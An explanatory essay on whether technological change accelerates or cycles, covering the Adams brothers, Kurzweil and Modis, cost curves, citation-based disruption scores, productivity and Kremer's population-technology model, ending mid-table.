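# Is technological change self-accelerating, or cyclical like human institutions?

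## What "accelerating", "monotonic" and "cyclical" mean

Technological change is the process by which people add, replace and sometimes lose techniques. Historians and economists disagree about its long-run shape. One view is that it is self-accelerating. Each technology helps people make the next, so the pace rises and never falls. The other view is that it is cyclical. Technology advances, stalls and retreats, much as states alternate between centralised rule, where a few people control decisions and resources, and decentralised rule.

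Two American brothers, the historians Henry and Brooks Adams, published both views around 1900. Henry's appears in *A Law of Acceleration*, a chapter dated 1904 in his autobiography, *The Education of Henry Adams*. He used coal as a gauge of social progress and roughly estimated that the power people got from the world's coal had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He checked this against ocean steamers. A passenger in 1905 could cross the ocean on a steamer of 30,000 horsepower, and halving that figure every ten years gives 234 horsepower for 1835, which he thought accurate enough.

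A quantity that doubles every ten years grows at a steady 7.2% a year, so Henry's nineteenth-century figures show fast growth but no acceleration in the rate. The acceleration comes from the earlier centuries, for which he had no figures. He suggested a doubling time of fifty or twenty-five years for the eighteenth century, and remarked that the exact period mattered little until people admitted the acceleration itself. But the acceleration he wanted them to admit depends on his guess at that period. He named people who could have supplied numbers, such as James Watt on the power of steam engines, but gave none himself.

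Brooks Adams set out the theory of *The Law of Civilization and Decay* (1895) in the preface to its second edition (1896). He wrote that societies oscillate between barbarism and civilization, by which he meant physical dispersion and concentration. The faster a society moves, the more it centralises. It is driven first by fear, which produces priests and soldiers, and later by greed, which produces traders and moneylenders. Wealth accumulates until capital controls everything, competition wears down the farmers and soldiers, and the society either stagnates, as he thought the Eastern Roman Empire had, or falls apart like the Western one. He attributed all this to a stock of "energy" that races supposedly possess in different amounts. He offered no way of measuring it, and that part of the book is racial speculation.

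Each brother could accept the other's law because Henry's described the power at people's command, while Brooks's described how societies arrange themselves. In his introduction to Henry Adams's *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (1919), a posthumous collection of essays, Brooks recalled that Henry read the manuscript of Brooks's book in 1893, judged it worth printing, and later annotated copies for new editions. Henry complained that Brooks gave sequences of fact without causes. Brooks declared full agreement with Henry's conclusions. Brooks's own theory also includes acceleration, since faster movement makes societies centralise. In *The Law of Civilization and Decay*, the age of steam centralises the world at London.

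### Stock, pace and change of pace

We need to distinguish the stock of technology, the pace of technological change, and the change in that pace. The stock is the set of techniques that a population uses and can reproduce at a given time, so it excludes a recipe in a library that nobody can follow. The pace is how fast the stock grows relative to its size. If we suppose for now that a number, *A*, can measure the stock, the pace is *g* = (d*A*/d*t*)/*A*, and the change in pace is d*g*/d*t*.

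People apply "accelerating" to two of these. A stock of 100 growing at a steady 2% gains 2 units in the first year and about 14 in the hundredth, so growth accelerates if measured in new techniques per year but not if measured as a percentage. The more interesting claim is that technology is self-accelerating in a strong sense, meaning that *g* itself rises.

"Monotonic" means never falling, so one has to specify which quantity never falls. The stock is monotonic if its growth rate, *g*, never drops below zero, and the growth rate is monotonic if d*g*/d*t* never drops below zero. A stock that gains exactly 2 units every year is monotonic, but its growth rate keeps falling towards zero and so is not.

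Growth at a constant percentage rate *g* is exponential, and every doubling takes the same time, ln 2/*g*, or about 35 years at 2%. Growth is superexponential if the percentage rate rises, so that each doubling takes less time than the last. An S-curve starts slowly, speeds up and levels off as it nears a limit. Henry allowed for an S-curve too. He wrote that if the human mind behaved like a vegetable, it would have to reach the limits of its growth.

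Hyperbolic growth is the superexponential case in which the percentage rate rises in proportion to size. *A Toy Model Mechanism for Greater-Than-Exponential Human Population Growth* states it for world population *N* as

d*N*/d*t* = *aN*²

where *a* is a constant. Dividing both sides by *N* gives a growth rate of *aN*, so twice the people means twice the rate. The solution is *N* = 1/[*a*(*t*₀ − *t*)], which goes to infinity at the date *t*₀. A small case shows why. Start with a size of 1 growing at 1% a year. The first doubling takes 50 years, the next 25, the next 12½, and so on. The whole endless series of doublings fits into 100 years.

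People usually expect such a curve because of a feedback in which a larger economy has more capacity to innovate and so may double faster. Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* points out that a human system on this path would become infinite in finite time. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population, and the curve reached infinity in 2026. Because no population can be infinite, the formula must break down before then, but it can't be used to predict what happens instead.

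Henry Adams proposed a "formula of squares", in which each century's force is the square of the last. The growth rate then doubles every century, which is superexponential but slower than hyperbolic growth, and never reaches infinity. He still calculated an end date in a 1909 essay, "The Rule of Phase Applied to History". He gave the mechanical phase of thought 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, the electric phase the square root of that, about 17½ years, and an "ethereal" phase the square root again, about four. Thought would thus reach the limit of its possibilities in 1921, or around 2025 if the mechanical phase had lasted a century longer.

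This calculation is worthless because its result depends on an arbitrary choice of unit. The square root of 300 years is about 17 years, but 300 years is also 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 months is 60 months, or five years.

### A stock that only rises, at a pace that cycles

A stock that starts at 100 might grow 1% a year for ten years, then 3% a year for the next ten, and keep alternating between the two rates.

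| Years | Growth rate | Stock at the end | Gain over the decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 1% | 110.5 | 10.5 |
| 10–20 | 3% | 148.5 | 38.0 |
| 20–30 | 1% | 164.0 | 15.5 |
| 30–40 | 3% | 220.4 | 56.4 |

The stock never falls, but its pace of growth goes down, up, down and up again. This history can therefore be called monotonic, based on the stock, and also cyclical, based on the pace, provided the alternation has a cause of the proper kind, which the table can't show. Two people who choose different labels will disagree only if neither says which column they are describing.

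Economists who study booms and recessions have long faced this problem. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, distinguishes classical cycles in the level of economic activity from growth cycles around its long-term trend and growth rate cycles in the growth rate itself. In *Time Series Decomposition and Measurement of Business Cycles, Trends and Growth Cycles*, Zarnowitz and Ozyildirim (2002) counted fourteen slowdowns relative to trend in the United States between 1948 and 2000, but nine business cycles with actual declines in activity over almost the same period. They also note that growth in West Germany and Japan repeatedly slowed in the first two decades after the Second World War without total output falling, as in the table.

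A chart of deviations from trend can therefore mislead. In the example, the stock grows by an average of just under 2% a year, and after the first slow decade it is about 9% below a line drawn at that average rate. The chart would show a decline over those ten years, although the stock grew by a tenth. The trend line also depends on the method used to estimate it, and Zarnowitz and Ozyildirim concede that every method is to some extent arbitrary. They also warn that trends and cycles influence each other. The wrong kind of smoothing can create fluctuations that were not in the data.

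If growth in the example instead alternates between −1% and 5%, the stock falls to 90.4 after ten years and then climbs to 147.3 after twenty, compared with 148.5 in the gentler history. A historian with one reading every twenty years could hardly tell the two apart, though in one of them people lost nearly a tenth of what they knew how to do. Evidence about the distant past often comes at much wider intervals than that, so even if a series only ever rises, there may have been losses between its points.

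### When ups and downs amount to a cycle

In a cycle, each phase helps to cause the next, so knowing the present phase helps to predict the following one. Alternation between fast and slow growth is not enough. If a coin toss set each decade's growth rate, at 3% for heads and 1% for tails, the result would contain fast and slow stretches that look like a pattern on a graph. These would be random fluctuation, because a long run of tails does not make heads more likely.

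Cycles need not be regular. Zarnowitz and Ozyildirim describe business cycles as recurrent but not periodic, and by the classic definition they cite, one cycle may last little more than a year and another ten or twelve. Stochastic cycling is a looser pattern, in which rise and fall repeat with a common cause but no fixed period. Gavrilets, Anderson and Turchin use the term in *Cycling in the Complexity of Early Societies* (2010), which presents a computer model of villages that conquer one another, pay tribute upwards and break away. A polity (any independent political unit, from a village to an empire) grows by winning wars. It collapses when it loses one, when its subchiefs rebel, or when its paramount chief dies and it breaks up. Large polities are relatively easy to rebel against, so growth makes collapse more likely. The model produces collapses without drought or overpopulation, and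 their timing depends partly on chance.

By this standard Brooks Adams did not quite describe a cycle, because nothing in the phase after a collapse produces the next rise. He explained how concentration leads to exhaustion and exhaustion to collapse, but he thought the survivors lack the energy to concentrate again and probably stay inert until "barbarian blood" arrives from elsewhere.

### Four questions inside the title question

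The question of whether technological change is self-accelerating or cyclical breaks up into four:

1. Does the stock of technology ever fall?
2. Does its growth rate keep rising?
3. Does the growth rate alternate, for a reason internal to the process?
4. Does any of this depend on what people choose?

The answers are partly independent. If the growth rate starts above zero and keeps rising, the stock can't fall, but a stock that has never fallen may be growing ever more slowly. Losing a single technique doesn't refute acceleration over the long run, though it does refute the claim that technology never goes backward, at least for the population that lost it. Acceleration and alternation can also coexist if "keeps rising" refers to the trend, as when the growth rate runs 1%, 3%, 2%, 4%, 3%, 5%.

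Choice is a separate matter again. A smooth curve could be the sum of millions of free decisions, and a violent cycle could be quite beyond anyone's control. The Adams brothers illustrate this rather well, because they disagreed about the shape of history and agreed that people do not steer it. A law of acceleration, Henry wrote, "cannot be supposed to relax its energy to suit the convenience of man". Brooks thought that conscious thought played an exceedingly small part in human fate. Neither of them got this from his curve. Coal output that doubles every ten years is just as compatible with people choosing to dig more coal as with their being unable to stop. (Whether machines can run and improve themselves without human decisions is a different issue from whether people can choose technology's course, although "autonomous" does duty for both.)

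Each of the four questions also has to be asked at a particular scale. If people in one valley forget how to smelt iron while their neighbours carry on, the stock falls in that valley but not in the world as a whole. Scale matters for institutions too. In Gavrilets and colleagues' model, even the ten most substantial complex chiefdoms lasted under 70 years on average, yet the average size and complexity of polities across the whole system settled within a century and stayed roughly constant. This is partly because the model fixes the number of villages and their basic productivity, and includes no invention. In the actual record, the average changed a great deal. *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022) starts from the marked increase in the scale and complexity of human societies over the Holocene, roughly the last 12,000 years.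 Some theorists model both levels, as in *A Multilevel Spiral model*, which has one part for the rise and fall within polities and another for the world system that contains them.

Political institutions can look cyclical within a single region and cumulative across the whole world, and the same may well be true of technology. Technology seems to progress while states rise and fall partly because people tend to describe technology worldwide and politics one state at a time. A fair comparison would look at both at the same scale, either in one region or across the world.

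## How the pace of technological change is measured

The stock of technology has no natural unit, so researchers cannot measure its growth rate directly. Instead, they list milestones, track the performance and cost of particular technologies, count patents and papers, or calculate how much output an economy gets from its inputs. Historians of earlier periods fall back on population and world output, and AI researchers test what their systems can do. These indirect measures can give different results for the same period.

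### Lists of milestones

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), by the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, is the best-known modern case for self-acceleration. Kurzweil describes two feedbacks. People use the tools from one round of innovation to make the next, so progress per year grows exponentially. And as a technology becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it, which raises the exponential rate itself. Any single method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually reaches its limits, and Kurzweil expects people to continue by switching to another.

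Kurzweil estimated that the rate of progress doubles about every ten years, so that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the year 2000's rate. A rate that doubles every decade adds up to about 14,800 years' worth over a century, and Kurzweil gets a larger figure by assuming that the doubling itself speeds up. Without that assumption, his law of accelerating returns describes only growth at a steady percentage rate, like Henry Adams's figures for coal.

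In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) used a list of major events, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, as evidence of long-run acceleration. He plotted the time from each event to the next against how long ago it happened. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the number of years by ten. The gaps shrink from two billion years, between the origin of life and complex cells, to fourteen years, between the personal computer and the Web, and the points lie close to a straight line. He got much the same line from fifteen lists and concluded that the acceleration doesn't depend on who picks the events.

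But suppose that one important invention appears every year, for ever, and that chroniclers simply remember recent ones better.

| Years ago | Inventions per year | Share remembered | Average gap between remembered inventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 in 2 | 2 years |
| 100 | 1 | 1 in 20 | 20 years |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 in 200 | 200 years |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 in 2,000 | 2,000 years |

Suppose inventions arrive at a steady rate of one a year, but chroniclers remember only a share *k*/*T* of those made *T* years ago. The average gap between remembered inventions of that age is then *T*/*k* years, or a fifth of their age if *k* is 5. On Kurzweil's axes these gaps form a straight line, so the chroniclers would draw the same graph he did even though invention had not accelerated. Combining fifteen lists would not correct the error if all fifteen omitted older inventions in the same way.

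The thought experiment shows that we can't tell acceleration from forgetting by looking at the graph. Kurzweil may still be right, since it would be very odd if people 50,000 years ago had invented as much in a typical century as people did in the twentieth. Old lists of events might help us tell the two apart. If a chronicler in 1800 already saw events crowding towards 1800, and modern lists leave most of those events out, then forgetting explains a good part of the line on the graph.

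Kevin Kelly raised a related objection in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*. The "singularity" is the moment when progress becomes so fast that nobody can see past it. Kelly pointed out that Kurzweil's graph always puts this moment at the present, whenever it is drawn. Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same graph in 1800 and found the singularity in 1800. The journalist Kevin Drum had extended Kurzweil's line to his own day and found the singularity there too.

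Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, called the extension "utterly invalid" because nobody can extend a straight line along a logarithmic time axis. He said the graph shows only past acceleration. That answers Drum, but it also means the graph doesn't support any date for the singularity. The graph doesn't support a ten-year doubling either, because on a line like the one in the table, the rate of remembered events doubles whenever the distance to the present halves. That takes 1,000 years starting from 2,000 years ago, and ten years starting from 20 years ago.

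### Modis and the slowdown that has not arrived

Kurzweil took his lists from Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who had drawn the opposite conclusion from them. Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, grouped 302 dates from thirteen lists into 28 milestones, from the big bang to the Internet. He defined the importance of a milestone as the complexity it adds multiplied by the wait until the next one, and assumed that all 28 are equally important. The complexity a milestone adds is then

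Δ*C* = *I*/Δ*T*

where *I* is the shared importance and Δ*T* is the wait. A milestone with a 50-year wait after it adds twice as much complexity as one with a 100-year wait.

Modis fitted two curves to these values, an exponential and the bell-shaped curve that describes the growth rate of an S-curve. The bell-shaped curve fitted somewhat better, with a confidence level of 70% against 30% for the exponential, though he warned that these figures leave out several sources of error, including the assumption of equal importance. The bell-shaped curve was at its peak, which implied that change was about to slow.

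In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) criticized Kurzweil's use of the data and disclosed that Kurzweil's fifteen lists were less independent than they looked. Modis had supplied the dates for one list himself, and another consisted of Modis's own guesses. A third was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class, and a fourth was an average of thirteen of the others.

The two curves gave different forecasts that could be checked against events. The exponential implied five new milestones between 2009 and 2021, and the bell implied none until 2033. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, counted none and considered his forecast confirmed. But Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counted the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone, which is ten years too early for the bell and fourteen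 years too late for the exponential. He refitted the bell to a new list of 14 milestones, beginning with the domestication of fire, and now expects the next one around 2050. The new list draws on 128 events, 25 of which he got from ChatGPT, whose training text presumably includes many older lists.

In the list published in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026), the waits between milestones from the Renaissance onwards are 287, 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. They have levelled off once but haven't yet started to lengthen, so the decline exists only in the fitted curve. Because Modis defines complexity as the inverse of the wait, the curve contains no information beyond the dates. He concedes that everything before the Renaissance fits an exponential and hardly affects the bell curve. The peak therefore depends on about five waits, and the last is included because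 he decided that AI qualifies as a milestone. Milestone lists seem too weak to support either man's forecast.

### Performance and cost curves

Engineers can measure a single technology far more precisely. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years. Economists now use "Moore's law" more broadly, for any technology whose unit cost *c* falls by a steady percentage:

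*c*(*t*) = *c*₀e^(−*mt*)

where *c*₀ is the cost at the start and *m* is the rate of improvement. Wright's law is older. The aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright found in 1936 that the cost of building an aircraft falls with the number already built:

*c*(*x*) = *c*₁*x*^(−*w*)

Here *x* is the total number of units ever made, *c*₁ is the cost of the first, and *w* measures how fast producers learn. If *w* is 0.32, each doubling of *x* cuts the cost by about 20%.

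Improvement depends on the passage of time in Moore's law and on production in Wright's. The two laws are hard to tell apart in practice because production of a successful technology tends to grow exponentially. If *x* grows exponentially at a rate *g*, Wright's law becomes Moore's law with *m* = *wg*. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested both on 62 technologies by forecasting later costs from earlier ones. Wright's law did best, with Moore's close behind.

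A constant rate of improvement, rather than a rising one, describes most technologies well enough. Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, modelled 53 technologies as improving at a constant average rate with random shocks, and this described the size of forecasting errors fairly well. The rates differ enormously between technologies. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2021) used patent data to estimate rates from 2% to 216% a year across 1,757 technical fields, with about four-fifths of the fields below 25%.

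Information technology is the main exception. In an earlier paper, *Superexponential Long-Term Trends in Information Technology* (2011), Nagy and colleagues examined six long series on the storage, transmission and processing of information, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. They could reject constant exponential growth in all six, but could not reject superexponential growth. Kurzweil had reported a similar pattern for 49 calculating machines and computers. Calculation speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. Moore, meanwhile, was lengthening his estimate of the doubling time for components on a chip. So the same industry can appear to be speeding up or slowing down, depending on the years chosen and whether one measures calculations per dollar or components per chip.

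Growth that has looked exponential so far may be the early part of an S-curve. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, calculated how soon the two can be told apart. When growth has reached 13% of its eventual ceiling, an exponential is only 15% above the S-curve, and before that the gap is even smaller. He argued that every real growth process levels off. This is surely true eventually, but the ceiling is hard to find. For example, he wrote that Internet use in the United States had already reached its ceiling at 72% of the population, but it has since passed 90%.

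Even a perfect set of curves would not measure the total stock of technology, because researchers plot only technologies that lasted long enough to leave a data series, and there is no common unit for lamps and vaccines. A curve also starts only once the technology exists, so it misses the step from having no vaccine to having one. Wright's law also can't account for producers forgetting what they learned, because it measures experience by the number of units ever made, which can't fall. Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, found that Lockheed lost much of its experience in building the TriStar airliner when production slowed.

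### Patents and papers

Patents and papers are dated and cover many fields. *Growth Rates of Modern Science* (Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz, 2021) puts long-run growth in scientific publications at about 4% a year, which doubles the number every 17 years. But a raw count gives a trivial patent the same weight as the patent for the transistor, and it rises whenever employers start rewarding people for publishing.

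Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time*, tried to measure what kind of contribution each work makes. They used 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, and scored each one by how later authors cite it. If a paper makes its predecessors obsolete, later authors should cite it alone. If it builds on them, later authors should cite it together with the works in its reference list. The score, called the CD index, is

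CD = (*n*₁ − *n*₂)/(*n*₁ + *n*₂ + *n*₃)

where *n*₁ is the number of later works that cite only the paper, *n*₂ the number that cite both the paper and its references, and *n*₃ the number that cite only its references. With six, two and two such works, the score is 0.4. The possible range is from −1, for a paper that consolidates earlier work, to 1, for one that displaces it.

"Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time" (2023) scores a work as more disruptive when later works cite it without also citing its sources. Based on citations in the five years after publication, the average score for papers fell between 1945 and 2010 from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to zero in the physical sciences. For patents on computers and communications, it fell from 0.30 in 1980 to 0.06 in 2010. Yet the number of highly disruptive works published each year stayed nearly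 constant while the total number of works grew greatly, so whether the data show a decline depends on whether one uses the average score or the count of highly disruptive works.

Researchers dispute how much of the decline comes from the databases. A paper with no recorded references scores 1 as soon as anyone cites it, because *n*₂ and *n*₃ must both be zero. Old records often lack references because nobody entered them. In *Dataset Artefacts Are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), Holst, Algaba and colleagues argued that the decline reflects the shrinking share of such records. In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), Park and colleagues replied that a statistically significant decline remains after excluding these records, even in their critics' own regression. They added that their critics' database contains nearly three times as many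 papers without references as their own.

Other critics have found different distortions. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024) pointed out that reference lists have grown longer, which raises *n*₃ and pushes scores towards zero regardless of what a paper has discovered. Macher, Rutzer and Weder (2024) noted that the patent data leave out citations to patents granted before 1976. Patents from the late 1970s therefore look too disruptive because they seem to have few predecessors, and correcting for this removes much of the decline. Some decline may well be real, but the original figures of 80% to 100% are unreliable. Even a real decline would be a change in how authors cite one another, and a paper that consolidates earlier work can still improve what people can make.

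### Productivity

Economists measure technology across a whole economy by what is left over. They take the growth of output and subtract the part that extra capital and labour can explain:

*g*(*A*) = *g*(*Y*) − *αg*(*K*) − (1 − *α*)*g*(*L*)

Here *Y* is output, *K* capital, *L* labour, and *α* the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, often about a third. If output grows 3%, capital 3% and labour 1%, the remainder is about 1.3%. Economists call it total factor productivity growth. It is the closest thing they have to a growth rate for *A*, but it also picks up better management, errors in the data and anything else that changes output. (Research productivity, the improvement obtained per unit of research effort, is a separate quantity and can fall while this one holds steady.)

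Measures of real output handle new goods poorly. To calculate real output, statisticians have to strip out price changes, and they can't compare the price of a new good with its price in a year when nobody sold it. Nordhaus (1996), in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, avoided this problem for lighting by pricing the light itself. A thousand lumen-hours cost about 40 cents in 1800 and about an eighth of a cent in 1992, even before adjusting for inflation. Conventional indices, which follow the prices of candles, lamps and fuel, miss most of that fall. Free goods, such as online encyclopaedias, hardly enter the output figures.

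Productivity also lags invention, often by decades. Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) traces the electrification of American factories. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electric motors supplied less than 5% of factories' mechanical drive in 1900 and only about half by 1920, when the large gains in productivity were beginning. Owners had to redesign their factories before electricity brought these gains.

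This delay can make the steady adoption of a single technology look like a cycle. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) shows that firms adopting a new technology spend heavily on training and reorganisation, which statisticians mostly don't count as output. Measured productivity therefore dips at first, then overshoots when the uncounted investment pays off.

### Which measure suits which question

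| Measure | Does the stock ever fall? | Does its growth rate keep rising? | Does the growth rate alternate for an internal reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milestones | No, because lists record only arrivals | Only if someone can correct for forgetting | No, there are too few events |
| Performance and cost | For one technology, if researchers measure its cost directly | Yes, one technology at a time | They can show alternation, but the cause needs other evidence |
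| Patents and papers | No, because documents outlive the skill to use them | For research activity, but not for techniques in use | They can show waves of activity in a field |
| Productivity | Not reliably, because recessions lower it too | Yes, where good national accounts exist, apart from new goods | It can show alternation, but delays may create it |

The table has no column for the question about choice because a growth rate alone isn't enough to answer it. Wright's law comes closest. If production drives costs down, governments and customers can speed up a technology's progress by buying more of it. But falling costs also lead people to buy more, and a cost curve alone isn't enough to tell which came first.

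## Why technology might speed itself up

Even a well-measured growth rate doesn't explain why technology should accelerate. The usual explanation is a loop between techniques and people, which rests on four premises:

1. Many people can use the same idea at once.
2. More people have more ideas.
3. Existing techniques make new ones easier to invent.
4. Better techniques support more people.

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) builds these premises into a model covering the last million years. It starts from the fact that ideas are nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves no less of it for others. Only one farmer at a time can use a particular plough, but a million can use its design, and inventing it takes the same work however many people use it. So if everyone has the same small chance of inventing something useful, a population ten times as large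 will make ten times as many inventions, and each person can use all of them. Food is different, because ten times as many farmers must share what they grow among ten times as many people.

Metalworking illustrates the other two premises. Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues note in *Rise of the war machines* (2021) that better metalworking led to iron ploughs, swords and eventually rifles. Iron axes also helped farmers clear forests for fields, which could feed a larger population.

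### From the loop to a finite date

The simplest version of the model is

d*T*/d*t* = *kNT*

where *T* is the stock of technology (*A* in the previous sections), *N* is the population and *k* is the inventiveness of an average person. Turchin and colleagues call it the Taagepera-Kremer model. The political scientist Taagepera (2014), in *A world population growth model*, points out that he had published a more general version two decades before others devised the simple one.

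Dividing both sides by *T* gives a growth rate of *kN*. If the population stays the same size, this rate is constant and technology grows exponentially. The first three premises therefore produce growth, but not a rising growth rate.

The acceleration comes from the fourth premise. Suppose that population is proportional to technology, so that *N* = *cT*. Then

d*T*/d*t* = *kcT*²

This is the equation for hyperbolic growth again, with technology in place of population. If *T*₀ is the stock at the start, *T* becomes infinite at *t* = 1/(*kcT*₀).

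Imagine a stock that starts out growing at 0.0625% a year and first doubles after 800 years. By then the population has doubled too, so there are twice as many inventors and the next doubling takes only 400 years. The two after that take 200 and 100. After 1,500 years the stock is 16 times its original size and is growing at 1% a year. All the remaining doublings then fit into 100 years, as in the earlier example that started at 1%, so the whole series takes 1,600 years, and at least one premise has to fail before then.

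### When feedback accelerates growth and when it doesn't

The simple equation assumes that twice as many people have exactly twice as many ideas, and that twice as much technology makes each person exactly twice as productive at adding to it. A more general version drops both assumptions:

d*T*/d*t* = *kN*^(*a*)*T*^(*b*)

The exponent *a* describes how inventions increase with the number of people. It is below 1 if inventors duplicate one another's work, and above 1 if they help one another, as they may in cities. The exponent *b* describes how existing technology affects invention. If *b* is 1, an average invention raises the stock of technology by a fixed percentage; if *b* is 0, by a fixed amount. If people find the easy inventions first, *b* can be negative.

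If population is again proportional to technology, the growth rate is proportional to *T*^(*a*+*b*−1), so it rises with technology only if *a* + *b* is more than 1.

| *a* | *b* | *a* + *b* | Growth rate after each doubling of *T* | Kind of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | Doubles | Hyperbolic |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Rises by 41% | Superexponential |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Stays the same | Exponential |
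| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Stays the same | Exponential |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Falls by 29% | Slowing |

In every row of the table, more technology leads to more people and more people lead to more technology, but growth accelerates in only two rows. Self-reinforcing growth therefore doesn't necessarily accelerate. Money in a savings account, for example, earns interest on its interest even if the interest rate never rises.

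If the total is above 1, the curve reaches infinity at a finite date, and a lower total makes that date later. If growth starts at 0.0625% a year, the curve reaches infinity after 1,600 years with a total of 2 and after 3,200 years with a total of 1.5.

Population needn't be proportional to technology. Kremer measures technology by how much a given workforce can produce on a given amount of land. Extra workers on the same land add less and less output, and he assumes that population grows until income per person is back where it started. Suppose eight times as many workers produce four times as much. If technology also doubles, they produce eight times as much, which is enough to support them all at the original income. Population is then proportional to *T*³, and the condition for acceleration becomes 3*a* + *b* > 1, which is much easier to meet. Growth can accelerate even if existing techniques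 don't help inventors at all.

With a fixed population, technology's growth rate rises only if *b* is above 1. Kremer considered a model in which *b* is about 4 and population has no effect on invention. The model matches most of population history, but it implies that each doubling of technology multiplies the growth rate by eight. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, and its growth rate came nowhere near rising eightfold, so Kremer concluded that *b* can't be more than 1.

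He also showed how to estimate both exponents. If *b* is below 1 and population grows at a steady rate *n*, whatever happens to technology, then technology eventually grows at *an*/(1 − *b*). Kremer took 2% technological growth and 1% population growth as typical of modern economies, and combined these with the pattern in earlier population figures. This gave *a* = 1.2 and *b* = 0.4. On these estimates, technology growth would have slowed down without more people, and a growing population caused the acceleration. The estimates do assume that the exponents are the same for hunter-gatherers and for modern laboratories, which is a lot to assume. (Machines that do research would count towards *N* as well, and people can build machines faster than they can raise children.)

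### Growth by combination

A separate argument is that techniques alone could produce acceleration. The sociologist William Ogburn argued in *Social Change* (1922) that inventors mostly combine things that already exist, so a larger stock gives them more to work with. The economist W. Brian Arthur developed a similar theory in *The Nature of Technology* (2009). The number of possible combinations rises much faster than the number of techniques. A hundred techniques make 4,950 pairs, and two hundred make 19,900. If inventors can combine any number of techniques at once, each new technique doubles the number of possible combinations.

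An example in *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* starts with 100 ideas and supposes that researchers test every pair, of which 1% turn out to be useful. The useful pairs become ideas that researchers can combine in the next round. Continuing the example for five rounds gives:

| Round | Ideas at the start | New pairs to test | Useful new ideas | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4,950 | 49 | 49% |
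| 2 | 149 | 6,076 | 61 | 41% |
| 3 | 210 | 10,919 | 109 | 52% |
| 4 | 319 | 28,776 | 288 | 90% |
| 5 | 607 | 133,200 | 1,332 | 219% |

Growth dips in the second round because the first includes a backlog of untested pairs, and then it accelerates sharply. If a smaller share of pairs were useful, growth could stay slow for thousands of years before accelerating, which may explain the Industrial Revolution.

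But researchers have to test these pairs, and the sixth round would contain about 1.7 million. If they can test only 6,000 per round, they will find 60 useful ideas per round however many pairs are waiting, so the stock of ideas will grow by a smaller percentage each round. If the number they can test grows by 5% per round, the stock of ideas will eventually grow by about 5% per round too.

*Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) models new ideas as combinations of old ones, based on the way agricultural researchers cross plant varieties. In the model, people soon have more possible ideas than they can process, so the ultimate limit is their capacity to turn those ideas into usable ones. The long-run growth rate therefore depends much more on how much effort people can put into research than on how fast the possible combinations multiply.

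Even unlimited testing of ideas might not make economic growth explosive. Jones (2021), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, showed that an explosive increase in the number of ideas tested can produce only exponential growth. In slides about this work, Jones (2022) illustrated this with a cookbook in which *N* ingredients make 2^*N* possible recipes. Suppose that each extra point of quality makes a recipe rarer by the same factor. The best of *K* recipes then has a quality of about ln *K*. With 2^*N* recipes, that is about 0.69*N*, so doubling the number of ingredients only doubles the quality of the best recipe. If the number of ingredients grows exponentially, so does that quality.

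This result depends on very good recipes being rare enough. If recipes became rare more slowly as their quality rose, as in the distributions that describe city sizes and large fortunes, the same cookbook would produce explosive growth. Nobody knows how quality is distributed among inventions that people haven't made yet.

Teng, an economist at Yale, notes that there is little empirical evidence on combinatorial growth, but patents provide some. *Schumpeterian Recombination and Scientific Progress* (Klein, 2015) describes a patent study publicised by the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems. The study found that most new patents combine existing technologies, as they nearly always have, while fundamentally new technologies now appear more slowly. So inventors do combine existing technologies, as Ogburn thought, but most of their combinations don't seem to become basic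 ingredients for later inventors, as the useful pairs do in the example.

### The regions that the sea cut off

Kremer looked for a case in which populations of different sizes had developed separately for a long time. Comparing modern countries wouldn't work, because they borrow technology from one another. He points out that Belgium is rich because it can use technology from everywhere, not because Belgians invented most of it.

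The end of the last ice age provides a test case. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the sea and flooded land bridges, nearly ending contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. If population density was about the same everywhere at the start, the larger regions had more people and therefore more potential inventors. The model predicts that by 1500, just after Columbus restored contact, the larger regions would have more advanced technology.

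| Region | Land (million km²) | People around 1500 (millions) | People per km² | Technology around 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 | 4.85 | The most advanced of the four |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 | Farming, cities and elaborate calendars |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 | Hunting and gathering, with boomerangs and spear-throwers |
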